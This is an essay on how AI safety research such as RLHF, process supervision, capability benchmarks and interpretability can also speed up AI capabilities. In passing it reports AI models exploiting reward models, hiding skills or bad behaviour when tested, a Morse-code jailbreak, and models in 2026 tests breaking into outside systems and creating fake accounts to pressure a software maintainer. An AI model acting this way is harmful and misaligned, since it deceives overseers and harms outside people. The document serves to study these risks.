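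For each comparison, training penalises the reward model by −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if P is 73% and 1.31 if P is 27%. Adjusting the model's scores to reduce the total penalty gradually brings them into line with what people prefer.

The third step can go wrong because the reward model only approximates human judgment. A language model trained hard enough against it may find answers that score well without being good. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model:

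objective = r(answer) − β × log(p_new / p_old)

p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is about 2.3β.

The 2017 experiments show why it also helps to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When the team collected them only at the start, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies.

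### Why the 2017 team counted it as alignment

Christiano and colleagues gave a capability motive and a safety motive in consecutive paragraphs. They wrote that removing the need for a well-specified reward would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". They then noted that a simple reward function often produces behaviour that satisfies the function but not the people who wrote it, and linked this to the concerns about misalignment that Bostrom and others had raised. They wrote that being able to communicate our real objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns.

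The results served both motives. With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for the simulated backflips, but learning them took only 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agents did. For the Atari games, the team estimated that a training run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

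In Christiano's later account, the low cost of human feedback was central to the safety case. The simplest plausible plans for alignment have people evaluate what an AI does and train it to do what they rate highly. Christiano expected simple versions to fail eventually, because people cannot judge the consequences of complicated actions and a capable system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. But before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human evaluation was too expensive to use at all, so they had no interest in these problems. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people would start on the fixes, many of which need the same machinery.

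### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

OpenAI's alignment team then applied the method to GPT-3, the company's largest language model at the time. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of many other prompts. A ranking of nine answers gave the reward model 36 pairwise comparisons to learn from.

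The team called the resulting models InstructGPT. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model, which was the same size as GPT-3, in 85% of comparisons with GPT-3, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

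The effects on safety were more mixed. InstructGPT models invented information in 21% of answers that should have relied only on a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but were no less biased. When asked to be toxic, they were much more toxic than GPT-3 because they followed instructions better. Ouyang and colleagues called this obedience perhaps the models' greatest limitation. During training, they had told the raters to put helpfulness to the user first.

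RLHF also lowered scores on some benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, a loss the team called an "alignment tax". Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the RLHF training recovered most of the loss, though InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. The team wanted a low tax because a high one would tempt developers to use unaligned models that performed better.

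Whether RLHF increased capability here depends on how capability is measured. If one of the reading tests were the measure, RLHF would easily pass Hendrycks and Mazeika's effect test, since the score went down. But RLHF improved the model's performance on customers' tasks more than a hundredfold increase in size did. It also took little computation: training the largest InstructGPT model required 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations a second), against 3,640 for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks, an argument that could also be made on purely commercial grounds.

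*InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an enthusiastic early reaction by an outsider, said that "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested". The InstructGPT team acknowledged in a footnote that companies commonly train models on human data before releasing them. The team said its purpose was different, because those companies want a model that does well at their particular task, whereas it wanted to advance alignment in general.

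### Christiano's defence and the $10 billion reply

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022. Two months later Christiano, who had left the company in early 2021, published a defence of his work on the method. He argued that researchers make progress by solving real problems one at a time, and that it is hard to interest anyone in how RLHF might fail before somebody has built it. Building it also taught alignment researchers how to turn an idea into a working system, a skill they would need for any later method.

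Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, bringing powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. He argued that RLHF had not yet been very important to companies' revenue, that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also compared avoiding RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn the public against new ones.

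Christiano wrote that each RLHF project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure, and that people should reject a vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. The projects he favoured include training models to answer correctly when people cannot easily check the answers, and studying cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers.

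One commenter found the claim about revenue baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The commenter said that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and credited it with most of that success. The commenter argued that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. The commenter also recalled telling people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI, and said that those who disagreed had relied on the assumption that it would not.

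Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but he and the commenter then found that they were defining AI investment differently. The commenter counted everything from start-ups to Google's internal spending, perhaps $200–500 billion in 2023. $10 billion was only 2–5% of that total, and Christiano said he would probably accept the figure on that definition. He guessed that an increase of that size might bring artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, one or two weeks closer. The commenter estimated about 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the extra money would go more directly towards that goal than most AI spending does.

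### The factual questions between them

Christiano and the commenter disagreed about how soon others would have built RLHF. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without any earlier alignment work. The commenter answered that Schulman was motivated by safety and might have held back if others had warned of the commercial effects. Anthropic was the only other major developer that the commenter knew to have set up RLHF, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI, so it was weaker evidence than a company with no connection to this group would have been. Even if no such company had RLHF in 2022, one might still have developed it by 2024.

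They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success RLHF explains. ChatGPT was free, had a simple chat window and ran on a stronger underlying model than the original GPT-3. By one estimate it had 100 million monthly users within two months, many of whom had presumably never tried a language model before. Christiano pointed to two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, and said he had seen only modest differences between their answers. This comparison is weak because OpenAI had trained the second model on answers that human reviewers rated highly, which is also a use of human feedback.

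InstructGPT offers a cleaner comparison. Raters preferred the full model about 73% of the time over a version of the same size that had only been trained to imitate the contractors' examples. That is a larger gap than "nearly as well" suggests, though we can't infer from it how many users ChatGPT would have lost without RLHF.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to provide another test in February 2023, when it behaved aggressively towards users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and took this as a sign that imitation alone did not yield a product a company could sell. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since other models without RLHF did not share some of its faults. One participant suggested as a compromise that RLHF may improve a model's good answers only a little but do much more to prevent bad ones, which matter a great deal to a large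 company worried about its reputation.

The remaining question is whether earlier deployment helped safety. Christiano argued that if people avoid making models useful, they underestimate what the models can do, and progress is then more abrupt when they find out. He expected most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous kind, and preferred spending to rise early so that it could not jump as suddenly later. The commenter worried more about the race, which brought in large companies that seemed less cautious than existing AI developers and might make regulation harder. Amodei later said that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. This counts somewhat against Christiano's argument, because it implies that having those models early was of limited use.

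Another criticism is that safety researchers should have left RLHF to companies, which were always going to train their products to do what customers want, and studied the ways it would fail. One reply was that a decade earlier many people had thought it hopeless to get human values into a reward function. On this view, if safety researchers helped the industry adopt a method for attempting it, that is an achievement, even if companies now regard the method as routine.

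### A small counterfactual

Simple arithmetic shows which of these disagreements matter most. Suppose that companies would have invested $300 billion a year in AI without ChatGPT, that ChatGPT added $10 billion a year until someone else would have released a similar product, and that progress towards dangerous AI is proportional to investment. Then:

years brought forward = (10 / 300) × s × m × d

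In this formula, s is the share of the extra investment that RLHF explains, m is how much more a dollar of that money advances dangerous AI than an average dollar of AI investment, and d is the number of years until others would have caught up.

Someone sympathetic to Christiano might choose s = ¼, m = 1 and d = ½, which gives about a day and a half. A critic might choose s = ¾, m = 4 and d = 2, which gives 73 days. The results differ by a factor of almost 50, though none of these values is absurd.

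Now suppose that having RLHF early made safety researchers more productive by a fraction p for the same d years. They gain p × d years' worth of work, and lose the time by which dangerous AI comes sooner. Since d multiplies both sides, it cancels out, and the early work did more good than harm if

p > s × m / 30

The sympathetic figures require a productivity gain of only 0.8%, and the critic's require 10%. In this model, how soon others would have built RLHF changes the size of the effect but not whether it was good. This agrees with Christiano's reply to a commenter who thought that work others would have done anyway must be neutral. Christiano said that doing things sooner matters and is the main kind of effect anyone has in most of science.

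The model treats a day of safety research in 2023 as equal to a day just before dangerous AI arrives. If the later day is worth ten times as much, because the field is larger and has better models to study, the required gains rise to 8% and 100%. Christiano expects the most effective work to come late, so this objection has some force against his view. He could answer that part of the lost time is recovered, because without ChatGPT the same investment would have arrived later and in more of a rush.

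### Process supervision and a "negative alignment tax"

The same pattern appeared in May 2023, when OpenAI published a method for training models to check mathematical reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model. Outcome supervision uses labels only for whether the final answer is right, while process supervision uses labels for whether each step is right, up to the first mistake.

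If a model reaches the right answer by luck because two errors cancel out, outcome supervision rewards the whole solution, while process supervision marks the first mistaken step as wrong. A process-supervised reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A solution whose three steps get 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.34.

People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The team then generated many solutions to each of 500 test problems and used two reward models, one process-supervised and one outcome-supervised, to select the best solution to each problem. The process-supervised model selected a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and it beat the outcome-supervised model regardless of the number of solutions available. On recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the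 process-supervised model scored 72.9% and the outcome-supervised model scored 63.8%.

These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison was not quite fair. The team then trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large process-supervised model in place of human labellers, and process supervision again gave better results. An earlier study of primary-school mathematics had found that the two methods performed about equally well. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to having used many more labels.

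OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) announced a record mathematics score and an "important alignment benefit" in the same opening paragraph. Process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse and makes that reasoning easier to follow, whereas outcome supervision might teach a model to exploit flaws in how people check its results. Because process supervision also improved performance, the team described it as having a "negative alignment tax" and hoped that developers would adopt it for that reason.

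"Negative alignment tax" and "capability externality" can both describe a safety method that also makes a model perform better, but the first term implies that the gain is a reason to adopt the method, and the second that it is a drawback. A funder who wants companies to use safe methods would rank process supervision near the top, while one who wants to avoid speeding up AI might turn it down. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) includes the same process supervision experiment in a survey of ways to make models more capable, and puts the improvement at about 8%.

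Lightman and colleagues tested only the capability half of the claim, by counting correct answers. They did not test whether process supervision makes a model more honest or less likely to exploit its overseers, so the safety benefit is supported only by argument. One critic complained at the time that the paper connected its work to safety only by analogy. The argument is reasonable, but testing it would require training a model with each kind of reward and then looking for bad behaviour. The team deliberately left the solution-writing model as it was and used the reward models only to choose among its answers.

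### From process supervision to reasoning models

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first major reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's credits for o1 name 21 "foundational contributors" to the reasoning research, including four of the ten people who wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* describes the mathematics team Hunter Lightman worked on as instrumental to the company's reasoning models. Lightman told TechCrunch that the team had been trying to make the models better at mathematical reasoning, which sounds more like a capability aim than the 2023 paper does.

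It is less clear whether the method itself carried over. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman recalled that a model trained with the new approach beat all of the team's earlier "bespoke systems" for mathematics. This suggests that the new approach replaced the earlier work at least as much as it continued it. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) says that large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to develop its own way of reasoning, including how to notice and correct mistakes. Neither account mentions rewards for individual steps. The 2023 project passed on people, experience and an interest in step-by-step reasoning, but there is no good public evidence that OpenAI trained o1 with process supervision.

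The o1 team also offered a safety argument. One member described how the model, when asked for a historical essay on making poisons from household materials, weighed the legitimate purpose against OpenAI's policy before answering. He expected better reasoning to help models follow the spirit of a safety policy as well as its letter. He then discussed the model's performance in a hacking contest, and better reasoning also improves hacking skill.

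Process supervision did not become the standard method, despite its negative alignment tax. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relies on outcome rewards, and that the scores from process reward models are often noisy. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a program can easily check millions of final answers, while step-by-step labels are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier for a model to exploit. Developers may therefore pass over a method that improves performance in an experiment for one that is easier to scale, even if the first method's developers consider it safer.

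### Preference training and capability training in 2026

Developers now combine several kinds of reward, partly because a program can check the answer to an equation or run tests on code but cannot determine whether a letter of condolence is tactful. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes reward models that give partial credit or score individual steps when checking the final answer provides too little information. It also describes general reward models, which learn people's preferences across many tasks and now extend to images and video.

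Some of these methods keep the step-by-step scoring of process supervision but not the human approval that made it attractive for alignment. Math-Shepherd, for example, has a model continue a partial solution several times and scores the latest step by how often the continuations reach the known answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75. This saves a great deal of labour because no person has to read the step. But the score measures whether the step helps reach the right answer, so a confusing or unjustified step can get the highest score.

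Mixing preference scores with other rewards makes a training run harder to classify than RLHF was in 2017. Suppose a developer trains a coding assistant on a reward based 70% on passing tests and 30% on a preference model's score. Training on the preference score might make the assistant admit when a test fails, or only make it sound more confident about code that passes. Under Larsen and Dean's strict rule, the whole run would be capabilities work, while under Anthropic's 2023 scheme, the preference training would be safety research. An accountant couldn't simply assign 30% of the compute to safety, because both parts of the reward adjust the same parameters in the same run.

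## Evaluations and benchmarks as a disputed case

A developer that trains a coding assistant by rewarding it for passing tests needs programming tasks and a program to mark the answers. Someone testing whether that assistant could break into a hospital's computers also needs tasks and a reliable way to mark them. Safety organisations put a lot of work into such tests, called evaluations, and many of them measure the same skills that make a model worth buying.

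### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation measures whether a model could do something if it tried, while a propensity evaluation measures when it would try. For example, an evaluator can test capability by telling a model to steal a password from a practice network. The evaluator can test propensity by giving the model an ordinary office task, leaving a password where the model will come across it, and recording whether the model uses it without permission.

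One early set of definitions used the term "safety evaluations" only for tests of what a model tends to do, not for tests of what it can do. Critics preferred to call the first kind "propensity" evaluations, because evidence of either kind can support a claim that a model is safe. What a model would try to do matters less if it is too weak to do much damage. Its hacking skill also matters less if there is strong evidence that it would never attempt an attack on its own, although a person could still misuse it.

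Two imperfect arguments can also give more assurance together than either gives alone. Suppose the evidence about a model's capability and the evidence about its propensity each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is only 1%. But one flaw could undermine both. A model that recognises tests may hide its skill in one and its bad behaviour in the other, which could raise the chance of both failing to as much as 10%.

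*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities that drew on more than 100 participants from 11 countries, includes both types. It limits its subject to technical research that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful". Yet it recommends testing capabilities such as AI research and acting autonomously, which AI companies are trying hard to improve. Most of the dispute is about tests like these. A more capable model will usually score higher on them, so they would fail the separability criterion described earlier, but a high score is a warning and nobody presents it as progress on safety.

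### How a test can speed up AI

A good test gives developers a target, especially if they can run it on experimental models, as in the earlier example of a hacking test. Precision helps here. When a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is roughly

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model solves half the tasks in a benchmark, the standard error of its score is about 7 percentage points with 50 tasks and about 2 points with 500. The larger test is better both for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and for detecting a small improvement from a new training method.

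The tasks can also become training material, and even a short description of one may be enough for someone to write a hundred more like it.

Evaluators also have to learn how to get the best performance out of a model, or they would underestimate the danger. Performance depends heavily on the "scaffold", the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of programming tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. A safety evaluator who used only the early scaffold would have missed about nine tenths of the tasks the model could solve, but publishing the better scaffold also gives customers a better coding assistant.

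Finally, a published score advertises progress. It can alarm a legislator and encourage an investor on the same day.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from real bug reports in twelve open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's code and has to fix the bug. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works.

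In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, an improved version of SWE-bench, as part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks. The framework treated the ability to complete software tasks unaided as a key sign of "Medium" risk from autonomous models. OpenAI worried that the original benchmark made models look weaker than they were. One hidden test, for instance, required a warning message whose exact wording did not appear in the bug report.

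OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each. It discarded any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of them, and chose 500 of the rest for a new benchmark. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Some of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

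AI companies soon began routinely reporting SWE-bench Verified scores when they released models. OpenAI's safety purpose may still have been sincere, since a test that underestimates a model is bad for risk assessment. Fixing the test also gave everyone a better measure of a valuable product. It is much harder to say how far the benchmark sped up AI coding, because companies had strong commercial reasons to improve at coding anyway and there is no comparison with a world without the test.

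In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many faulty tasks had survived the 2024 review. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One task's hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

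That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If all were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure little further progress.

The other reason was that models had been trained on the answers. The bug reports and their solutions were public, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included a detail from the software's later release notes. When prompted, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also reproduced parts of the original fixes. A higher score may therefore reflect more memorization of the test, even without deliberate cheating.

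To someone tracking risk, faulty tasks make a model look weaker than it is, and remembered answers make it look stronger. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, on which it found less contamination, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI tried to avoid the problem of public answers with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems announced in November 2024 and kept almost entirely private. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%; the previous best was 2.0%. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* relays a forum post's claim that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems did not know of OpenAI's involvement, even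 after the announcement.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the statements and solutions, except for a set of 50 still in preparation, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

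Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch told only some of them and admitted that it should have been more systematic. Tamay Besiroglu, one of its founders, said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness.

Critics and defenders also disagreed about what OpenAI could do with the problems. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and OpenAI reportedly said it had not used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Critics wanted the agreement in writing, though one contributor doubted that even this would help, since outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept to it. Others objected that a company could promise not to train on the problems and still test experimental models on them, keeping whatever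 changes raised the score. In their view, some contributors who thought they were helping to build a warning system had given one company a better tool for improving its models.

Later results provide some evidence on whether models had memorised answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* covers the benchmark's hardest tier, which then had 48 problems. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of them, and Epoch withheld the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the withheld problems (25%) and three of the others (11%). With so few problems, chance could easily produce this gap, but if the model had memorised solutions, one would expect it to do better on the problems OpenAI had.

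This comparison cannot resolve the objection about experimental models. If OpenAI had used its 28 problems to choose better training methods, its models would have improved at the unseen problems too. Withholding some problems helps keep the score accurate, but does not stop a developer from using the rest as a target.

Two complaints that critics often made together also lead to different views on exclusive access. Someone who mainly wants a fair comparison between companies would give all of them access or none, while someone who mainly wants to slow AI down might prefer that one company have access rather than five. For a newer collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI promises in its *FrontierMath* terms to sell access to the marking programs on equal terms and never exclusively. This addresses fairness but may widen the programs' use in AI development.

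FrontierMath has needed repairs as well. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, leaving 338 problems in the benchmark. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them.

### Mechanize

On 17 April 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, three researchers from Epoch, announced in *Mechanize, Inc* (2025) a company that would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data for AI to enable "the full automation of the economy". An AI agent in such a workplace might have to use a computer, coordinate with colleagues and change its plans after an interruption. The simulation scores the agent's work, and the score serves as the reward for reinforcement learning. The same simulation could serve as an evaluation if the developer recorded the score without training on it.

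Many people concerned about AI risk were angry. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor". Critics on a forum for effective altruists, whose donors have funded much AI safety work, complained that money given partly for safety had helped develop people who were now speeding up AI. They asked whether Mechanize would use evaluations built at Epoch, and whether it would have to pay for them. One commenter suggested that an organisation whose views change may owe its donors any unspent money.

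The founders argued that full automation would produce abundance and much higher living standards, and they wanted it "as soon as possible". Barnett and colleagues put total US wages at about $18 trillion a year and the world's at about $60 trillion. They expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary work rather than from "geniuses in a data center". One of their investors considered such geniuses the greater danger. A critic replied that nobody could automate the whole economy without also helping companies automate AI research.

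Defenders added that the founders had been openly sceptical about AI risk for some time, and that Epoch had set out to understand AI, not to take a side on safety. Jaime Sevilla, who leads Epoch, wrote that he had helped start the organisation to gather evidence about AI and its risks, had become less worried as he learned more, and wanted its work to be useful to people with any view on the subject. The donors had also received the research they paid for.

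Mechanize is easy to classify because its founders say plainly that they want more capable AI. It is harder to say whether Epoch's earlier work was safety research. If intent is the test, colleagues who worked on the same benchmark may give different answers. The founders' move shows that people who know how to measure AI can also help build it, much as graduates of safety courses can take capabilities jobs, but it doesn't show that Epoch's published research had done more for capabilities than for safety.

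### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, produces perhaps the best-known measurement in AI safety. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for how each model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In the original results, the horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a horizon of one hour becomes eight hours in 21 months.

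People often misread the figure, as one of the measure's main authors explained for METR (2026). A four-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person four hours, not that it can work alone for four hours. It usually finishes those tasks much faster than a person would. The author also warned that the measurements are imprecise.

In the same month the venture capital firm Sequoia called the performance of such agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". It projected that agents would "work reliably" by 2028 on tasks that take an expert a full day, and by 2034 on tasks that take a full year. The measure uses a 50% success rate, which is hardly reliable, so Sequoia promised investors more than the measure supports.

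*Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 post by someone who had made a task for METR, uses this example to argue that the graph probably increases existential risk. The post compares the graph to Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip companies came to treat that prediction as a schedule and invested enough to meet it. The post argues that AI companies and investors can act on METR's graph more easily than the public can. It argues that it would be better to build tests that favour a particular direction for AI, such as tests of whether people can monitor a model's reasoning.

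One reader objected that the graph could not have caused the trend, because the trend already existed when METR published the graph in March 2025. The objection holds for models released before then, but it doesn't rule out an effect on later investment.

A METR researcher, speaking personally, had already answered a similar criticism. He said that AI companies already believed in self-improving AI and aimed to build it, while the public did not, so outsiders mainly learned from the graph what insiders already knew. If the graph's main effect were to attract investment, he would expect companies to ask METR how to make their models better agents, and to publish plans to reach a 16-hour horizon by a certain date. He had seen neither. An employee of an AI company agreed that the company's interest in long tasks had nothing to do with METR's benchmark. Both had reason to see their employers'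 work favourably, but their claims are at least specific enough to test.

METR has tried to limit the hype in small ways. The researcher said METR did not publish a leaderboard or colour the graph by company, and that it added caveats and follow-up studies. He rejected stronger measures, such as publishing less often or making a worse benchmark, though he thought they might become attractive later.

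METR also keeps many tasks private, mainly so that models cannot learn the answers. In the discussion of *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, a METR author said that it had not published one set of short tasks, written to test older models. Including older models made the trend clearer by extending its history. An early version of the graph used only models released within six months of one another, and its 95% interval for the horizon a year later ran from 30 minutes to two years.

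In other cases METR has chosen to publish, releasing a collection of tasks, software and guidelines for measuring dangerous autonomous abilities, partly because there were few concrete proposals that a developer could run. It also published descriptions of a large set of tasks used in the graph. *How to game the METR plot* points out that these descriptions would help a company raise its score. Many of the longer tasks were hacking contests or machine-learning engineering, and a company could pay contractors to write more tasks of the same kind. Its models might gain little general ability as a result, and the graph would then mislead people about how much AI had advanced.

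### Why regulators want the measurements

The main defence of capability evaluations is that many safety policies cannot work without them. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Open Philanthropy uses the term "if-then commitments" for a common form of such promises, in which a developer must take certain precautions if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. People who disagree about how far away the danger is can accept the same rule, because it applies only if the danger arrives. But somebody has to measure whether a model has the dangerous capability. If only the developer can do so, outsiders have to trust a company that would lose money by reporting the result.

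In 2023, Paul Christiano, who had encouraged ARC Evals (later renamed METR) from the start, argued more broadly that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. He also argued that information about AI's abilities mostly benefits people outside the field, since those building the models already know a good deal. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times the harm from speeding up AI.

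He thought the cost was small partly because progress made now leaves fewer easy improvements for later. For better AI agents, he guessed that bringing progress forward by one day would give back half a day later. He also guessed that a day of preparation once AI is very powerful is worth about two days now. The result is

0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0

so the gain and the loss cancel. He was sympathetic to values from 0 to 0.9 for the time given back, which would make the result anything from the loss of a day to a gain of 0.8 days. The benefit of a better-informed public would come on top. This reasoning depends on companies actually running out of easy improvements, and on governments using what they learn.

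A rule based on thresholds needs trustworthy results, but the tasks don't have to be public. An independent evaluator can publish a score, its margin of error and a general account of the method while keeping the questions secret. Song and colleagues go further and suggest secure facilities in which the evaluator cannot copy the model and the developer cannot learn exactly which tests the evaluator ran. This would make it much harder for the developer to use the test as a target. The drawback is that other researchers could not check for faulty questions, and both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath contained many.

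### What rivals can share

Song and colleagues also consider what competing companies and countries could safely tell one another. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share information about aviation safety. If a developer finds that a new model could help criminals around the world, warning its rivals so they can prepare may be in its own interest. But methods for "eliciting *more* dangerous capabilities from a system, rather than just testing them" might be too sensitive to share.

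The distinction is useful for deciding what to publish. A warning that a model can help with a type of cyberattack helps defenders prepare, whereas the exact prompts and tools would also help attackers. The distinction is harder to apply when designing the test, because an evaluator who doesn't try hard to draw out a model's abilities may report that it is harmless when it isn't, as GPT-4's scores with two scaffolds showed. Song and colleagues themselves call for better elicitation methods and say that current tests cannot rule out a given dangerous capability. Researchers discovered only after one model's release that it would explain how to build bombs if they asked in Morse code. Biologists face a related problem when they create a dangerous organism to study defences against it.

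Testing can also do harm directly. During 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had given the models internet access. METR separately investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. In a UK AISI test in July, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It had run the test with internet access and without the model's usual safeguards against hacking. Evaluators have good reason to remove such safeguards, because they need to know what a model could do without them, but removing them is likely to make any accident worse.

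## Interpretability, theory and automated research that serve both ends

People who design a hacking test know which skill it measures, but researchers who study how neural networks work or develop mathematical theories of agents often can't say what their results will be useful for. These researchers often draw the line between safety and capabilities at the end of a project, when they choose who may read the results.

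Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by examining the calculations that turn its input into its output. The most ambitious version of this work, *mechanistic interpretability*, tries to reverse-engineer those calculations in detail. Ngo places it near the alignment end of his grid, but it has also helped people design new kinds of language model.

### From induction heads to new architectures

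*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) investigates how language models learn from the text they are given, without further training. The Anthropic team, which included Amodei and Kaplan, hoped that understanding a model's internal structure would help researchers fix present safety problems and anticipate those of stronger models. They also thought this kind of learning mattered for safety in itself, because it makes a model's behaviour after a long text harder to predict.

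An *induction head* is a mechanism that continues repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Mrs Okonkwo" and later reaches "Mrs" again, the mechanism makes "Okonkwo" a more likely next word. The first of its two parts records, for each word, the word before it. When the model reaches the second "Mrs", the other part finds the earlier word recorded as following "Mrs", which is "Okonkwo", and raises its probability. This works for any pair of words, including pairs that did not appear in training.

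Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models during training and switched off individual components more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed just as the models suddenly became much better at using context. In small models, switching the heads off removed much of this ability. In large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most of the ability was mainly correlational.

Nine months later, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used these ideas to design a competitor to the Transformer, the standard architecture for language models. A Transformer uses "attention", which compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State-space models need less computation because they carry forward a fixed-size summary, but they were worse at language.

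To find out why, the team tried two toy tasks that they linked to the induction-heads research. In one, the model had to recall what had followed a special marker. In the other, associative recall, it read a sequence such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and had to answer "2". Existing state-space models did poorly, so the team designed a new layer, called H3, for these tasks:

| Model | Marker task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
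|---|---:|---:|---:|
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
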